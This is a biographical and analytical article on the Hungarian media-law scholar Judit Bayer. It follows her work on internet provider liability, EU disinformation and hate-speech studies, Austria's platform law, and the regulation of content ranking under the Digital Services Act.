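# Judit Bayer: career of a Hungarian media-law scholar

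## Legal training and the 2007 study of internet provider liability

Judit Bayer is a Hungarian lawyer who studies how the internet, online platforms and artificial intelligence change freedom of expression and the media. She is an associate professor of media law and international law at Budapest Business University and a senior research fellow at the University of Münster in Germany, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's profile *Judit Bayer*. On 8 September 2026, the Hungarian parliament elected her chair of the Independent Public Media Board, the new body that exercises the owner's rights over public media, as the daily Népszava reported in *Megszavazta a parlament a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait* (2026).

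Bayer trained in constitutional law. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *A háló szabadsága* (2004) ("The freedom of the net"), at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, with István Kukorelli as supervisor and Gábor Halmai as consultant. The thesis is dated 13 September 2004, and Új Mandátum published it as a book. She is already called "dr." on the title page, but this shows only that she had a law degree, because Hungarian law graduates also use the title. The University of Münster's *Judit Bayer*, a profile from her first fellowship there, lists a PhD on internet regulation and a habilitation (a postdoctoral qualification for senior university teaching) on data protection, both in constitutional law. It does not give the year of the PhD, or the university or year of the habilitation. Searches of Hungarian doctoral records have not turned up these details, or the place and year of her law degree.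 A further thesis, *A nyilvános diskurzus jogi keretrendszerének átalakulása* (2026), has been pending at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences since June 2026, for the Academy's own doctorate.

In her 2004 thesis, Bayer examined how the constitutional principle of free expression could work better online. She thought it a mistake to regulate the internet like radio and television, because viewers receive a finished stream of programmes, whereas internet users choose what to call up and anyone with an hour to spare for an internet café can publish. She also thought that good legislation, including the repeal of rules where necessary, would protect speech more reliably than no legislation, and one of her examples was the American rule that exempted service providers from liability without conditions. She reasoned that once a page is online, copies of it may sit on any number of servers and home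 computers, so a government that tries to suppress it will usually fail, or will act so crudely that much protected speech disappears as well. She raised the possibility that a restriction could lose its constitutional justification simply because it was ineffective.

The thesis dealt with defamation, hate speech and material harmful to children. Bayer left out copyright, child abuse images and data protection, although she had worked on data protection before. She thought copyright deserved its own book, and states hardly disagreed about child abuse images. She covered both subjects in her next large work, which she wrote in New Zealand.

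### The fellowship and the question of liability

In 2006 Victoria University of Wellington appointed Bayer as the first InternetNZ Senior Research Fellow in Cyberlaw. InternetNZ, a non-profit that promotes the development of the internet in New Zealand, funds the fellowship for legal research on the internet and telecommunications. Bayer studied intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a provider or platform for content that its users post. She finished *Liability of Internet Service Providers for Third Party Content* in May 2007.

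New Zealand had no statute on provider liability at the time, though a copyright reform was under way. Courts would have had to apply rules that legislators had written for newspapers, broadcasters and bookshops to internet companies, and the results were hard to predict. In defamation, for instance, a provider could plead that it had spread a statement innocently, but it had to prove this. Foreign rulings had already shown the risk to providers. In 1998 French judges held a web host liable for photographs of Estelle Hallyday that anonymous customers had put online because, they said, the host should have monitored its server.

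An internet service provider (ISP), as Bayer uses the term, may offer any of four services. The most basic is access to the network, which she compares to a telephone connection. Hosting, the storage of customers' pages and files, raises the most legal questions because the material stays on the provider's machines. Caching automatically makes temporary copies of pages so that later requests travel a shorter distance. Some providers also run search tools. These distinctions affect what a provider can know about the material. It learns nothing about a page that is cached automatically, but staff who select a page for copying because they expect many visitors may well know what it contains.

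Bayer argued that internet providers have no duty regarding content they carry but did not supply. Providers had looked like the natural defendants when unlawful material first appeared online, because they had technical control and the author was often anonymous. Bayer replied that control without knowledge does not make anyone a publisher. Newspaper staff read and edit a letter before printing it, but nobody at an ISP reads a forum post before it appears, and an employee who did would often be unable to judge whether it was lawful.

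Bayer made an exception for providers that give up their neutrality. In *Universal Music Australia v Cooper* (2005), an Australian court held a provider responsible for a music piracy site that it had hosted for free in exchange for advertising on the site. The judge did not believe that a commercial host would make such a deal without looking at the site. In Bayer's view, the exemption assumes that providers neither know the content nor discriminate between sites, so a company that knowingly treats one site differently can lose the exemption.

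Blogs, discussion forums and YouTube did not fit this description, so Bayer named them second-layer service providers. They use an ISP's services and supply some content of their own, but they also carry what other people write or film. There can be further layers, since a blogging site serves the blogger, who in turn serves the people who comment. There is often more material than the operator can check. Bayer observed that if bloggers were liable for failing to moderate comments, it would be illegal to leave a blog unattended. She considered the liability of these sites entirely unclear.

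### Six procedures scored on six goals

To find a rule for New Zealand, Bayer compared how other countries handled complaints. The dominant model was notice-and-takedown, in which a provider removes content after a complaint to keep its legal immunity. Under the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner or an authorised agent sends a notice with a name, an address and a statement of good-faith belief, and the host takes the material down without judging the claim. The user may file a counter-notice, and the material can return after ten days if the owner has not sued. The process was less balanced in practice. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter, whose research Bayer cites, had found that many notices were false, some served to silence critics or competitors, and users hardly ever sent a counter-notice.

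The British regulations of 2002, which put the European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive into national law, apply to every kind of unlawful content. A host must remove material once it has actual knowledge that the material is unlawful, so the host has to decide for itself whether a complaint is sound. There is no counter-notice procedure, so an author whose lawful page is removed must sue either the complainant or the host. Bayer pointed out that a lawsuit against the host defeats the purpose of a scheme meant to keep hosts out of court.

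In Australia, a public authority handled complaints about offensive content. The authority, the communications regulator, could order an interim removal by six o'clock on the next business day while a classification board rated the material. Providers did not have to make any legal judgement and abuse was unlikely, but the system was expensive and, in Bayer's view, mainly symbolic. None of the 33 sites that the authority found potentially prohibited in November 2006 was in Australia.

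Canadian providers had voluntarily used a different procedure, notice-and-notice, in copyright cases. The provider forwards the complaint to the user and leaves the content up unless the user or a court decides otherwise. The procedure also works for file-sharing between users' own computers, where the provider hosts no content to take down.

The remaining two entries in her comparison are readings of section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. Under the early reading, from about 1996 to 2001, providers had complete immunity for what others posted. Under the later one, they were liable, as booksellers are, once they knew of the illegality. Bayer believed that the later reading had taken over and left providers without any protection. She overstated this even on her own evidence, because she cites several decisions between 2001 and 2005 in which providers that had received notice kept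 their immunity.

She then scored each procedure on six goals, giving 1 if it misses the goal, 2 if it reaches the goal partly or only sometimes, and 3 if it fulfils the goal. The last column below is calculated from her scores, excluding "finds offender".

| Procedure | Certainty for ISPs | Resists misuse | Quick removal | Finds offender | Free expression | Low cost | Mean | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
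| Notice-and-notice (Canada) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| DMCA (US) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.60 |
| Section 230, early reading (US) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| Notice, classification, takedown (Australia) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| Section 230, later reading (US) | 2 | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2002 regulations (UK) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

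Across all six goals combined, notice-and-notice and the DMCA tied for first, and the British rules came last. Bayer then dropped the goal of finding the offender. She had rated it the least important on average, and copyright owners could already identify users by suing an unnamed defendant. Without that goal, notice-and-notice alone ranked first.

She described the numbers as "purely symbolic" and said the averages depend on which goals and procedures one includes. They also depend on single judgements. She gave the DMCA a 2 for free expression because of the counter-notice, which she reported was almost unused. If she had scored the law on how it worked in practice and given it a 1, its mean would have fallen to 2.50 and there would have been no tie.

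A plain average is also flawed because it treats every goal as equally important in every case. Bayer thought their importance varied, so in a separate table she rated five goals, again from 1 to 3, for five kinds of content. She left out certainty for providers because it matters everywhere. She gave quick removal a 3 for child abuse images, where an actual child's interests are at stake, and for defamation and privacy, where the harm is practically beyond repair. She gave it a 1 for copyright, since a few days make little difference to the owner's income.

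Bayer did not combine the two tables, so the following calculation is an illustration, not her result. It multiplies each score by the weight of the goal and divides the total by the sum of the weights. For notice-and-notice in copyright cases, with the goals in the order of the table above, this gives (3×3 + 1×2 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×3) ÷ 10 = 2.80.

| Kind of content | Notice-and-notice | DMCA |
|---|---|---|
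| Copyright | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| Hate speech | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| Privacy | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| Defamation | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| Child abuse images | 2.40 | 2.80 |

The scale is so crude that the gaps of less than a tenth in the middle rows mean very little. The top and bottom rows are clearer. Notice-and-notice suits copyright, where false complaints are a real danger and costs matter. For child abuse images the order reverses, because speed and identifying the offender matter most and there is hardly any protected speech to lose. Her priorities therefore support the separate procedure she proposed for such images.

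### The proposal

Bayer recommended notice-and-notice as the general rule for New Zealand, with eleven additions. The scheme depends on a distinction she had drawn in discussing section 230, between liability for content and a duty to cooperate. The law would declare that access, hosting, caching and search providers are not liable for what others post, but it would fine them for failing to follow the procedure. Because the fine would be for the provider's own omission and never for a user's words, the obligations are consistent with the exemption from liability.

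Under Bayer's proposal, the complainant writes to the provider, which forwards the complaint to the user with a warning that if the content stays up past a deadline, the complainant will receive the user's personal data and may sue. Bayer suggested a deadline of eight days. The matter normally ends if the user deletes the material; otherwise, the provider hands over the data. Only a court can order disclosure before the deadline, and a court can order immediate removal at any stage. If the provider has only a nickname or an anonymous email address, the complainant can ask for an injunction against the specified content and username.

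Users whom the provider cannot reach get less protection. If a reasonable effort to find them fails, the provider removes the content. They can have it restored by giving a name and address, which then go to the complainant. Providers remove search links and cached copies when they learn that the original is gone. Bayer also wanted providers to close accounts sparingly, and only on a court order or by their own decision, because losing a connection punishes everyone in the household.

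The obvious weakness of the procedure is that it is slow. Eight days is a long time for a false accusation or a private photograph to remain online, and Bayer had given quick removal her highest rating in defamation and privacy cases. She conceded that the delay might be unacceptable there. But she replied that people accused of defamation are often only exercising a lawful right, which makes careful review before removal especially necessary, and that a complainant in a hurry can ask a court for an injunction. This is a fair answer on principle, but it moves the cost to the injured person. Bayer accepted this when she wrote that a procedure with judicial review cannot be among the cheapest. She did not regard the need to sue as an extra burden, since anyone defamed by a newspaper is in the same position. Under the DMCA, by contrast, a complainant could have another person's speech removed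 just by sending a notice, a power she thought nobody in history had held before.

Bayer gave less attention to a second difficulty. A user who believes a post is lawful can keep it up, but after eight days the complainant learns who wrote it, without a judge having reviewed the complaint. The complainant's own details stay hidden from the user unless the complainant wishes otherwise. Earlier in the study, Bayer had noted that some plaintiffs want a name only to act outside court, for example to dismiss an employee who has criticised the firm. Such an employee would have eight days to choose between deleting the criticism and being identified to the employer. Among possible misuses, she listed the risk that courts might grant disclosure orders too easily, but her automatic disclosure needs no order.

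Bayer reversed the default for child abuse images. A host would have to remove them, under threat of a fine, when notified by the police or a hotline (an organisation that receives and checks reports from the public), or when it otherwise had actual knowledge of them. A complaint from a member of the public would not trigger automatic removal. The host would tell the user, and would leave the material in place if the police asked it to wait. Bayer placed more responsibility on providers here because such images are relatively easy to recognise, but a provider that failed to act would face only the fine, not a charge of distributing the images. In file-sharing cases, a provider would notify the user first and might have to inform the police after repeated infringements, since people can download disguised files without knowing what they contain.

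Bayer did not extend the notice-and-notice rule to blogging sites, MySpace or YouTube. Once they had actual notice that something was illegal, she wanted them to remove it or otherwise deal with it, or else be liable as though they had supplied it themselves. She argued that these sites invite particular kinds of content, often do not know who their users are, and usually handle less data than an ISP. She also argued that they are not indispensable, because a banned user can still set up a website. She compared an ISP to a home and a site like YouTube to a social place, where visitors have to respect the house rules.

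This is the weakest part of the study. Bayer chose for these sites the kind of liability that she had rated lowest for free expression. She had given it that rating because it leads companies to remove whatever looks suspicious. Her point about the amount of data was also weak, because it depends on the market position of the companies being compared, as she partly admitted in a footnote. Her argument that a banned user can go elsewhere holds only while the user can still reach the audience there. Bayer observed in 2007 that such sites were growing in number and popularity, and every user who moved from a personal homepage to one of them lost the protection that notice-and-notice was meant to give.

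## Studies commissioned by the European Parliament and other bodies

Between 2016 and 2021, Bayer co-wrote five studies for the European Parliament. In 2020 she reviewed a draft Austrian law for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Much of this work concerned social media platforms. Her 2007 proposal had given users of such sites little protection.

The European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) requested four of Bayer's five parliamentary studies, and its special committee on foreign interference (INGE) requested the other. When a committee wants expert advice, one of Parliament's policy departments, its in-house research services, hires outside authors and publishes their text. The authors alone are responsible for the opinions, and Parliament does not adopt their recommendations by publishing them. A committee cannot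 turn a recommendation into law by itself, because the European Commission normally proposes EU legislation.

### Media pluralism

Bárd, Bayer and Carrera (2016), in *A comparative analysis of media freedom and pluralism*, compared the structural conditions of the media in seven member states. According to the European Parliament's abstract, they argued that a "systemic failure" of democracy in several EU countries had removed the basic conditions for a pluralist media, and that the distorted media in turn kept democracy from working properly.

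If that is right, a country in this position will have trouble repairing its own media, because the politicians who would have to pass the reforms benefit from the distortion. This is a reason to act at the European level, and the authors proposed enforceable measures for the whole EU.

The 2024 European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) has a similar purpose, but no source shows that the study influenced it. In the 2025 summary of her Academy thesis, Bayer wrote instead that the rise of the platforms and the disinformation crisis of 2015–2016 had forced the EU to act, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights had by then strengthened the legal case. In her account, earlier EU initiatives on pluralism, from the 2000s onwards, had gone no further than projects and inquiries because the EU lacked both the powers and the political consensus.

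### Disinformation from 2019 to 2021

LIBE next requested a study on social media. Bayer wrote *Disinformation and propaganda* with Natalija Bitiukova, Petra Bárd, Judit Szakács, Alberto Alemanno and Erik Uszkiewicz. The study assessed how disinformation and strategic political propaganda affected the rule of law, democracy and fundamental rights. The European Parliament published it on 28 February 2019, three months before the European elections.

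The study covered both disinformation, which commonly means false or misleading material spread deliberately, and propaganda, which can also consist of true statements selected and repeated for effect. It focused particularly on the role of the platforms that carried the material.

They concluded that concerted campaigns were limiting democracy, human rights and the rule of law throughout the EU, as The Shift News reported in *Propaganda, disinformation and social media limiting democracy* (2019). The newspaper mentioned disinformation in the Brexit campaign and allegations that increasingly authoritarian governments used micro-targeting, which means using voters' personal data to aim political messages at narrow groups. In this account, propaganda that dominates the public conversation harms even the voters it doesn't deceive, because they lose the debate they need to choose a government.

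A claim about the whole EU needs strong evidence of cause and effect, which is hard to get. Bayer wrote in 2025 that nobody can establish with complete certainty how a platform's decisions about what to show people affect society, and she concluded that strict rules on the matter would be unworkable and disproportionate. On this view, lawmakers can require platforms to disclose what they do and reduce risks, but have little basis for prescribing exactly what users should see.

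INGE asked for an update, which Parliament published in April 2021. Szakács and Uszkiewicz stayed on, and Bernd Holznagel, Katarzyna Lubianiec, Adela Pintea and Josephine B. Schmitt joined. The new study, *Disinformation and propaganda*, covered January 2019 to January 2021. Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues (2021) found that the problem had changed considerably in those two years. Disinformation increasingly merged with genuine content, and its sources had become even harder to identify. Its impact was particularly strong when it came from people with high political authority whom citizens trusted.

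Both changes make the problem harder for the law to address. Deleting a post that mixes accurate reporting with a false conclusion also removes the accurate reporting. Closing a foreign troll account causes little loss to public debate, but voters have a strong interest in hearing what their own prime minister says, even when it is untrue. Bayer was already working on the second problem in 2020, when she asked in the title of an article whether hate speech by persons of authority needed a lower legal threshold.

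The update also covered responses to disinformation. Governments inside and outside the EU had introduced various measures, and civil society groups were working to make people more resistant to manipulation. Psychologists had learned in more detail how manipulation and resistance to it work. Bayer and her colleagues recommended laws and policies to protect democracy and fundamental rights, and wanted a "structured informational ecosystem" to promote these values. The second aim is much more ambitious than removing false posts because it concerns how people come across information.

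Bayer developed this idea with five co-authors, among them Holznagel and the media-law scholar Irini Katsirea, in *The fight against disinformation and the right to freedom of expression*, a 106-page study for LIBE that Parliament published in July 2021. LIBE wanted to know how to balance measures against disinformation with freedom of expression. Bayer and her co-authors examined the European legal framework and the roles of everyone involved in the information landscape. They recommended reforming this landscape, which Parliament described in its summary as "attention-based, data-driven", and regulating platforms' rights and duties in content moderation.

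The first recommendation targets the platforms' business model. A platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so it has a reason to promote whatever holds their attention, true or not. Reforming that incentive is easier to reconcile with free expression because no official would have to decide which statements are false. The second recommendation is necessary because platforms moderate content anyway, and users need some protection when a platform removes their lawful posts.

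The Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU regulation on online intermediaries, also gives platforms procedural duties and requires them to address risks to society. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, before either of the 2021 studies appeared, so they cannot have prompted the proposal. They could have affected Parliament's amendments, but there is no evidence that they did. INGE's report, the European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022), acknowledges as a group the studies the committee had requested. This confirms that the update was part of the committee's material, but does not show that any particular recommendation came from it.

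The EU's code of practice on disinformation took a similar approach. As Bayer pointed out in 2025, the code does not define disinformation. It deals with the environment in which people communicate, and gives users, fact-checkers and researchers more power in relation to the platforms. This avoids the difficulty of separating false content from genuine content, but leaves open what the code is meant to reduce.

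Bayer returned to the subject in 2024 with "Disinformation and AI in the AV Sector", a twelve-page chapter for the European Audiovisual Observatory in Strasbourg, which publishes information on the film and television industries. Maja Cappello edited the volume, a guide to the law on AI in the audiovisual sector. In her thesis summary a year later, Bayer expected generative AI to cause a serious "epistemological crisis", a breakdown in people's ability to know what is true. The EU's AI Act requires transparency about such systems, but she did not think this would solve the problem, because of the rule's design and the difficulty of enforcing it.

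### Hate speech and the Austrian platform law

Much hate speech is already a crime, so the question for regulators is who should enforce the law online. In *Hate speech and hate crime in the EU* (2020), written for the European Parliament's LIBE committee, Bárd and Bayer argued that hate speech threatens the dignity and equality of the people it targets and also blocks rational public debate, "without which no democracy can exist". If hate drives people out of a discussion, restricting it may protect speech as well as limit it.

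Bárd and Bayer divided their recommendations into counter-speech and counteraction, and thought that legal regulation and law enforcement addressed only "the tip of the iceberg". They also had reservations about the existing European approach, which included a voluntary code of conduct that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had signed with the Commission in 2016. The Commission's monitoring showed that the companies were removing a growing share of the posts reported to them. Bárd and Bayer, like other critics, replied that little could be learned from this figure about how much lawful speech the companies removed by mistake. The code also had no procedure to protect the people whose posts were removed.

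Later researchers cite the study, for instance in *The fight against digital hate speech*, an article on the EU's regulatory approach.

Three months after the study appeared, Bayer had the chance to apply these concerns to a bill when the OSCE's Representative on Freedom of the Media commissioned her and Jan Kalbhenn, a colleague at Münster, to review Austria's draft Communication Platforms Act. Their review dealt with the bill's wording. The office sent it to the president of the National Council, Wolfgang Sobotka, and to the Federal Chancellery on 15 October 2020 (OSCE, 2020), while legislators could still amend the bill.

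The draft Austrian act required platforms to remove reported content within 24 hours if a layperson could see that it was illegal, and within seven days if it needed closer examination. Bayer and Kalbhenn (2020), in *Legal Review of the Austrian Federal Act on Measures to Protect Users*, accepted this basic approach. Because large platforms were already deleting posts under their own terms of service, Bayer and Kalbhenn thought the biggest change would be the rights the law gave to users, and their main proposals aimed to strengthen those rights.

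| Issue | Austrian draft | Advice of Bayer and Kalbhenn |
|---|---|---|
| Content to remove | A list of crimes, including insult and blasphemy | Take insult and blasphemy off the list |
| Time to request a review | Two weeks | At least three months |
| Result of a complaint to the regulator | A proposed settlement or an opinion | A clear route to a court |
| Transparency | Reports on the handling of illegal content | Cover all moderation, including ranking |
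| How platforms decide | Not specified | Consider guidelines on who decides and how |
| Platforms covered | Over 100,000 users or €500,000 in turnover | Define the scope more precisely |

Their most serious objection was the lack of a route to a court. Under the draft, users would first ask the platform to review its decision and could then go to a complaints office run by the broadcasting regulator's support company. The office could only suggest a settlement or give an opinion. Austrian courts review administrative decisions, and neither of these is one, so a user who was still dissatisfied might have nothing to appeal. The regulator could fine a platform up to €10 million, but only for inadequate procedures or other breaches of the law, and a fine would not settle whether the user's post had been lawful.

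Bayer and Kalbhenn objected to insult on practical grounds. Whether a remark is an insult depends on the context, the speaker and the audience, and even courts with plenty of time reach different conclusions. Platforms would have to decide within days, often with automated tools that are especially bad at such judgements. On blasphemy, they thought the law should permit mockery of a religion, while another Austrian offence on the list already covered incitement against its followers. They did not ask for Holocaust denial to be removed from the list. International standards conflict on it, as the European Court of Human Rights consistently refuses to protect it, while UN bodies do not support a ban unless there is incitement.

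Critics of the draft feared overblocking, the removal of lawful posts by companies trying to avoid fines. Bayer and Kalbhenn were too confident that the design eliminated this danger. They reasoned that users whose posts had been removed could also complain, so a platform could get into trouble for deleting too much as well as too little. But by their own account, the draft did not explicitly give those users the right to complain; they inferred it from the text. They also noted that a platform might face endless contradictory requests, with a post's author asking for it to be restored and other users asking for it to be removed again.

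Bayer and Kalbhenn cited an official evaluation of the first three years of Germany's similar law, the Network Enforcement Act, which had found no proof of systematic overblocking. However, companies had made many deletions under their own terms of service, and the law did not require them to report these deletions. Users who lost a post this way also lost the law's guarantees of an explanation and a review, and had to bring a contract claim in court at their own risk. Bayer and Kalbhenn therefore wanted platforms to report every removal, whatever rule they had used.

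They also wanted platforms to stay neutral towards opinions and not discriminate between users. They admitted that no existing legal standard required Austria to impose this, and that private companies have no general duty to carry anyone's content. They left open how far a company may go in removing lawful posts. Still, the review marks a clear change from 2007, when Bayer proposed no comparable safeguards for people who post on sites such as YouTube.

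In *Austria draft Communication Platforms Act fails freedom of expression*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 asked Austria to withdraw the bill. It objected that the draft delegated censorship to private companies and undermined the EU's work on the DSA. Bayer and Kalbhenn agreed that in principle a court, or an authority answerable to one, should decide on removals. The disagreement is about what would happen without the law. If platforms go on deleting posts under their own rules, even an imperfect law may leave users better off. But a law with short deadlines and fines gives companies a new reason to delete posts, and the German figures could not show how strong that reason is.

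Austria introduced the law as part of a package against online hate in 2021 and 2022. *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* (2023), by The Future of Free Speech, reports that the law raised concerns about its breadth and the obligations it put on smaller platforms. Bayer and Kalbhenn had warned that the low thresholds could burden non-profit sites and start-ups, but they also saw a benefit in covering small sites, some of which had become havens for extremist content.

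Some of their other advice resembles the DSA, which gives users at least six months to challenge a platform's decision and requires platforms to explain how they rank content. Again, no source connects the two. Disclosing ranking criteria was also not a new idea in 2020. Bayer and Kalbhenn had pointed to Germany's new media law, which already required it.

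## Posts, fellowships and research in Budapest and Münster

Bayer wrote most of her commissioned studies while she was teaching in Budapest. She took up her post at the city's business school in September 2016, according to the curriculum vitae in *Digital rights of an interconnected society*, her fellow's profile from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum. By the winter of 2020–21 she was an associate professor there, according to the University of Münster. Her profiles use different English names for the school, but Budapest Business School, Budapest Business University of Applied Sciences and today's Budapest Business University are the same institution.

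In August 2020 she also became a research fellow and guest researcher at Münster's Institute for Information, Telecommunication and Media Law, where she works on platform regulation and human rights. Bernd Holznagel, her co-author on two of the Parliament studies, is a professor there. She kept her Budapest post, and the university later gave her research leave to write a book while colleagues took over her teaching.

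### Fellowships, grants and edited books

A Schumann Fellowship supported her first winter in Münster. According to the University of Münster's *International Fellowships*, the Karina and Erich Schumann Centre invites experienced academics to spend several months at the law faculty and gives them a research grant for the length of their stay. Bayer used the time to organise an international series of online workshops on hate speech and platform regulation. No source shows that the grant also paid for the workshops.

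The workshops led to a book. Bayer, Woods and Holznagel recall in its introduction that the idea came up in a Münster café. The pandemic forced all their meetings online, which allowed them to widen the planned series and bring in researchers from other continents. The project overlapped closely with the University of Münster's *Hate Speech & Platform Regulation*. In the recordings there, Jacob Mchangama spoke on South African hate speech law, Maria L. Vazquez on Argentina and Ashwini Shiwal on India, and all three wrote for the book.

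*Perspectives on Platform Regulation* (2021), edited by Bayer, Holznagel, Päivi Korpisaari and Lorna Woods, has 34 contributors and 601 pages. Hate speech remained the main case study, but the book also covers disinformation, data protection and media law. In the foreword, the media-law scholar Monroe Price described a "regulatory deficit", meaning a well-founded public wish for action that governments have not yet met, combined with a proper understanding of the constitutional limits on what they may do.

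According to the introduction, older rules no longer fitted. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 assumed that access, hosting and content could be told apart, as Bayer had done in New Zealand, but platforms combined them, and courts declined to apply the directive's immunity to eBay or to a newspaper's comment section. In her own chapter, Bayer argued that lawmakers should first define the platforms' role in the chain of communication, especially in collecting and ranking what others have written, and ranking has been central to her research ever since.

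In 2021–22 the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) funded an international course at Münster through its programme for virtual academic collaboration. The course led to a second edited volume, *Code and Conscience* (Bayer and Grimme, 2024). Christian Grimme, a computer scientist at Münster, was responsible for the course, which the university listed as *AI, Human Rights and Ethics (SoSe 2022)*, and Bayer's CV names her as a co-teacher. The contributors draw on law and information science to discuss subjects such as policing, surveillance and data protection. The book also describes the teaching method, in which students from different countries and disciplines worked in groups and taught one another.

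CAIS gave Bayer a six-month fellowship to develop her idea of "microscopical" violations of rights, harms that are tiny for each person but large in total. She discussed it in a workshop, in interviews and by correspondence, and assembled an international consortium to plan a further project. According to CAIS, the participants accepted that regulation gives too little weight to harm to society because it focuses only on violations of individual rights. Bayer described her discussion partners as like-minded, so their agreement was not a strong test of the idea.

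CAIS also paid for the open-access edition of her main book on the subject, *Digital Media Regulation within the European Union* (Bayer, 2024). She dates the idea for it to spring 2021, when she was finishing the platform volume and reading the first drafts of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), its companion law on competition. New proposals kept arriving and delayed the book by more than a year. She left out the EU's data laws and its directive on abusive lawsuits to keep the subject manageable, and closed the manuscript in February 2024. She disclosed using ChatGPT, DeepL and other AI tools to polish the English.

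### Small harms to many people

The procedure Bayer recommended in 2007 began with a complaint about a particular page. With content ranking, the automated selection and ordering of what each platform user sees, there is rarely such a page to complain about. Users can object to a post they see, but they cannot know which posts the system ranked too low for them to notice.

Bayer argues that communication is complete only when a message reaches an audience. In her view, the internet lets almost anyone in a democracy publish, but platforms largely decide what other people see. She therefore focuses on the right to receive information, which is part of freedom of expression. She acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights has mainly understood this as a right to information held by public authorities, but she wants it to extend at least to information on matters of public importance.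 She does not claim a right to the truth or ask the state to supply the information itself.

Ranking interferes with this right only slightly in any one case. If a platform puts a sensational video above a report on the health service because the video will hold people's attention longer, a user who misses the report loses very little. The loss is normally too small for the law to address, and the user will probably never notice it.

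Even a determined user would have trouble suing. Courts look at the case before them and are not used to adding up the losses of people outside it. Human rights primarily bind states, and the platform is a private company. It can argue that the user agreed to its terms, or that an algorithm did the ranking automatically, even though people programmed the algorithm. Since the Lüth judgment of 1958, German courts have allowed constitutional rights to influence disputes between private parties. Some have applied this principle, called horizontal effect, to platforms, but its limits are still disputed, and it does not help a user who cannot show any appreciable loss.

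Small restrictions matter more in total, because they affect millions or even billions of people every day. Bayer regards rational public debate as a public good that people create together and that democracy needs. If many small restrictions damage it, the harm belongs to no one in particular, so a system that waits for complaints will not respond. She concludes that the state has to manage the risk in advance by setting rules for the environment in which people receive information.

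The last step needs a legal basis, because the state is not automatically responsible for a harm that individuals cannot remedy. Bayer finds one in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to take positive steps to secure media pluralism, and in similar German and Hungarian constitutional doctrine. Those duties arose from concern about the range of available content. She extends them to the companies that control access to it, because a wide choice of newspapers is of little use if one or two ranking systems determine which articles people find.

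She also draws on the German Constitutional Court's climate decision of March 2021. As Bayer reads it, the court required the state to protect the climate for the sake of future people's rights without having to identify those people or whoever was causing the harm. This supports her view that a right can remain individual even when the remedy has to be collective. The comparison is less helpful on evidence, because governments can measure emissions and set a limit for them, but there is no comparable measure of how much distortion public debate can withstand.

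Bayer cites the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who has described how people may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or may suffer too little harm to bring a claim. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) makes a related argument in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026): EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals, so collective risks from AI largely fall between the legal categories.

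### An example, and the problem of proof

Bayer's main example is a systematically distorted information environment. The available information may not be diverse enough or may not represent the opinions people hold, or false and misleading material may overwhelm the rest. During an election or a pandemic, this can affect not only the right to information but also other rights, including the right to life.

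Suppose a platform has five million users in a country, and its ranking system shows each of them one fewer report a week about a corruption inquiry. No user could identify the missing report or win damages for it, but over a ten-week election campaign, coverage of the inquiry would lose 50 million views.

Withholding the reports distorts the campaign because they all concern the same inquiry. If the system had withheld reports on a different subject from each user, the total would still be 50 million, but most subjects would have reached most voters. Bayer argues separately that such scattered losses increase polarisation, because people who each receive a personal selection come across opposing opinions less often and end up in parallel realities. A regulator would have to compare the treatment of subjects across all users to detect the distorted campaign, and study what individual users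 see over time to detect polarisation.

In the fellowship profile, Bayer went further and said the cumulative effect grows exponentially, like a virus. This may be true of a false story that users pass on to one another, but it doesn't follow for ranking in general, where a platform can make the same small change to a million feeds without those users influencing one another. The argument doesn't depend on exponential growth, because many small effects already add up to a large one.

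Proof is the most serious difficulty, as Bayer concedes in her remarks on disinformation. She describes the method of her Academy thesis as qualitative legal analysis, without empirical data collection. The thesis can therefore show why existing remedies would miss a cumulative harm, but not how large that harm is.

Some researchers see people as largely passive recipients of what commercial platforms show them, while others see them as active readers who choose and interpret. Bayer finds ample empirical support for both views and thinks the truth is a mixture. She also accepts that nobody can guarantee that people who prefer sensational or false stories will receive good information on public affairs. A law on ranking can prevent less of the resulting harm when users' own preferences explain more of what they see.

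Because of this uncertainty, Bayer relies on disclosure and risk management instead of strict rules. The data that companies disclose may later show whether stricter rules are justified. Her position is not entirely settled, however, because elsewhere in the thesis summary she calls state intervention in the criteria for selecting content a legitimate aim. The two views are compatible if this statement is about the purpose of regulation and her objection to strict rules is about the means, but the state would then have a strong duty and rather weak tools for fulfilling it.

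### The argument applied to three EU laws

The DSA, with its risk duties for very large platforms, comes closest to Bayer's ideas. Because it came before the book and thesis, they mainly explain and assess the law. The DSA keeps the old liability model for hosting alongside the new duties. According to Bayer, it also removes part of the uncertainty about horizontal effect, because an EU regulation that authorities can enforce now requires platforms to take users' fundamental rights into account.

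Bayer picks out three provisions of the DSA that affect how platforms select and present content. They prohibit dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make, and require platforms to separate advertising from other content and to explain their recommendation algorithms. None of them requires a platform to rank particular content first. She compares the DSA to a cooperative research programme in which companies, authorities, researchers and users all have tasks, and regards it as the start of a long process.

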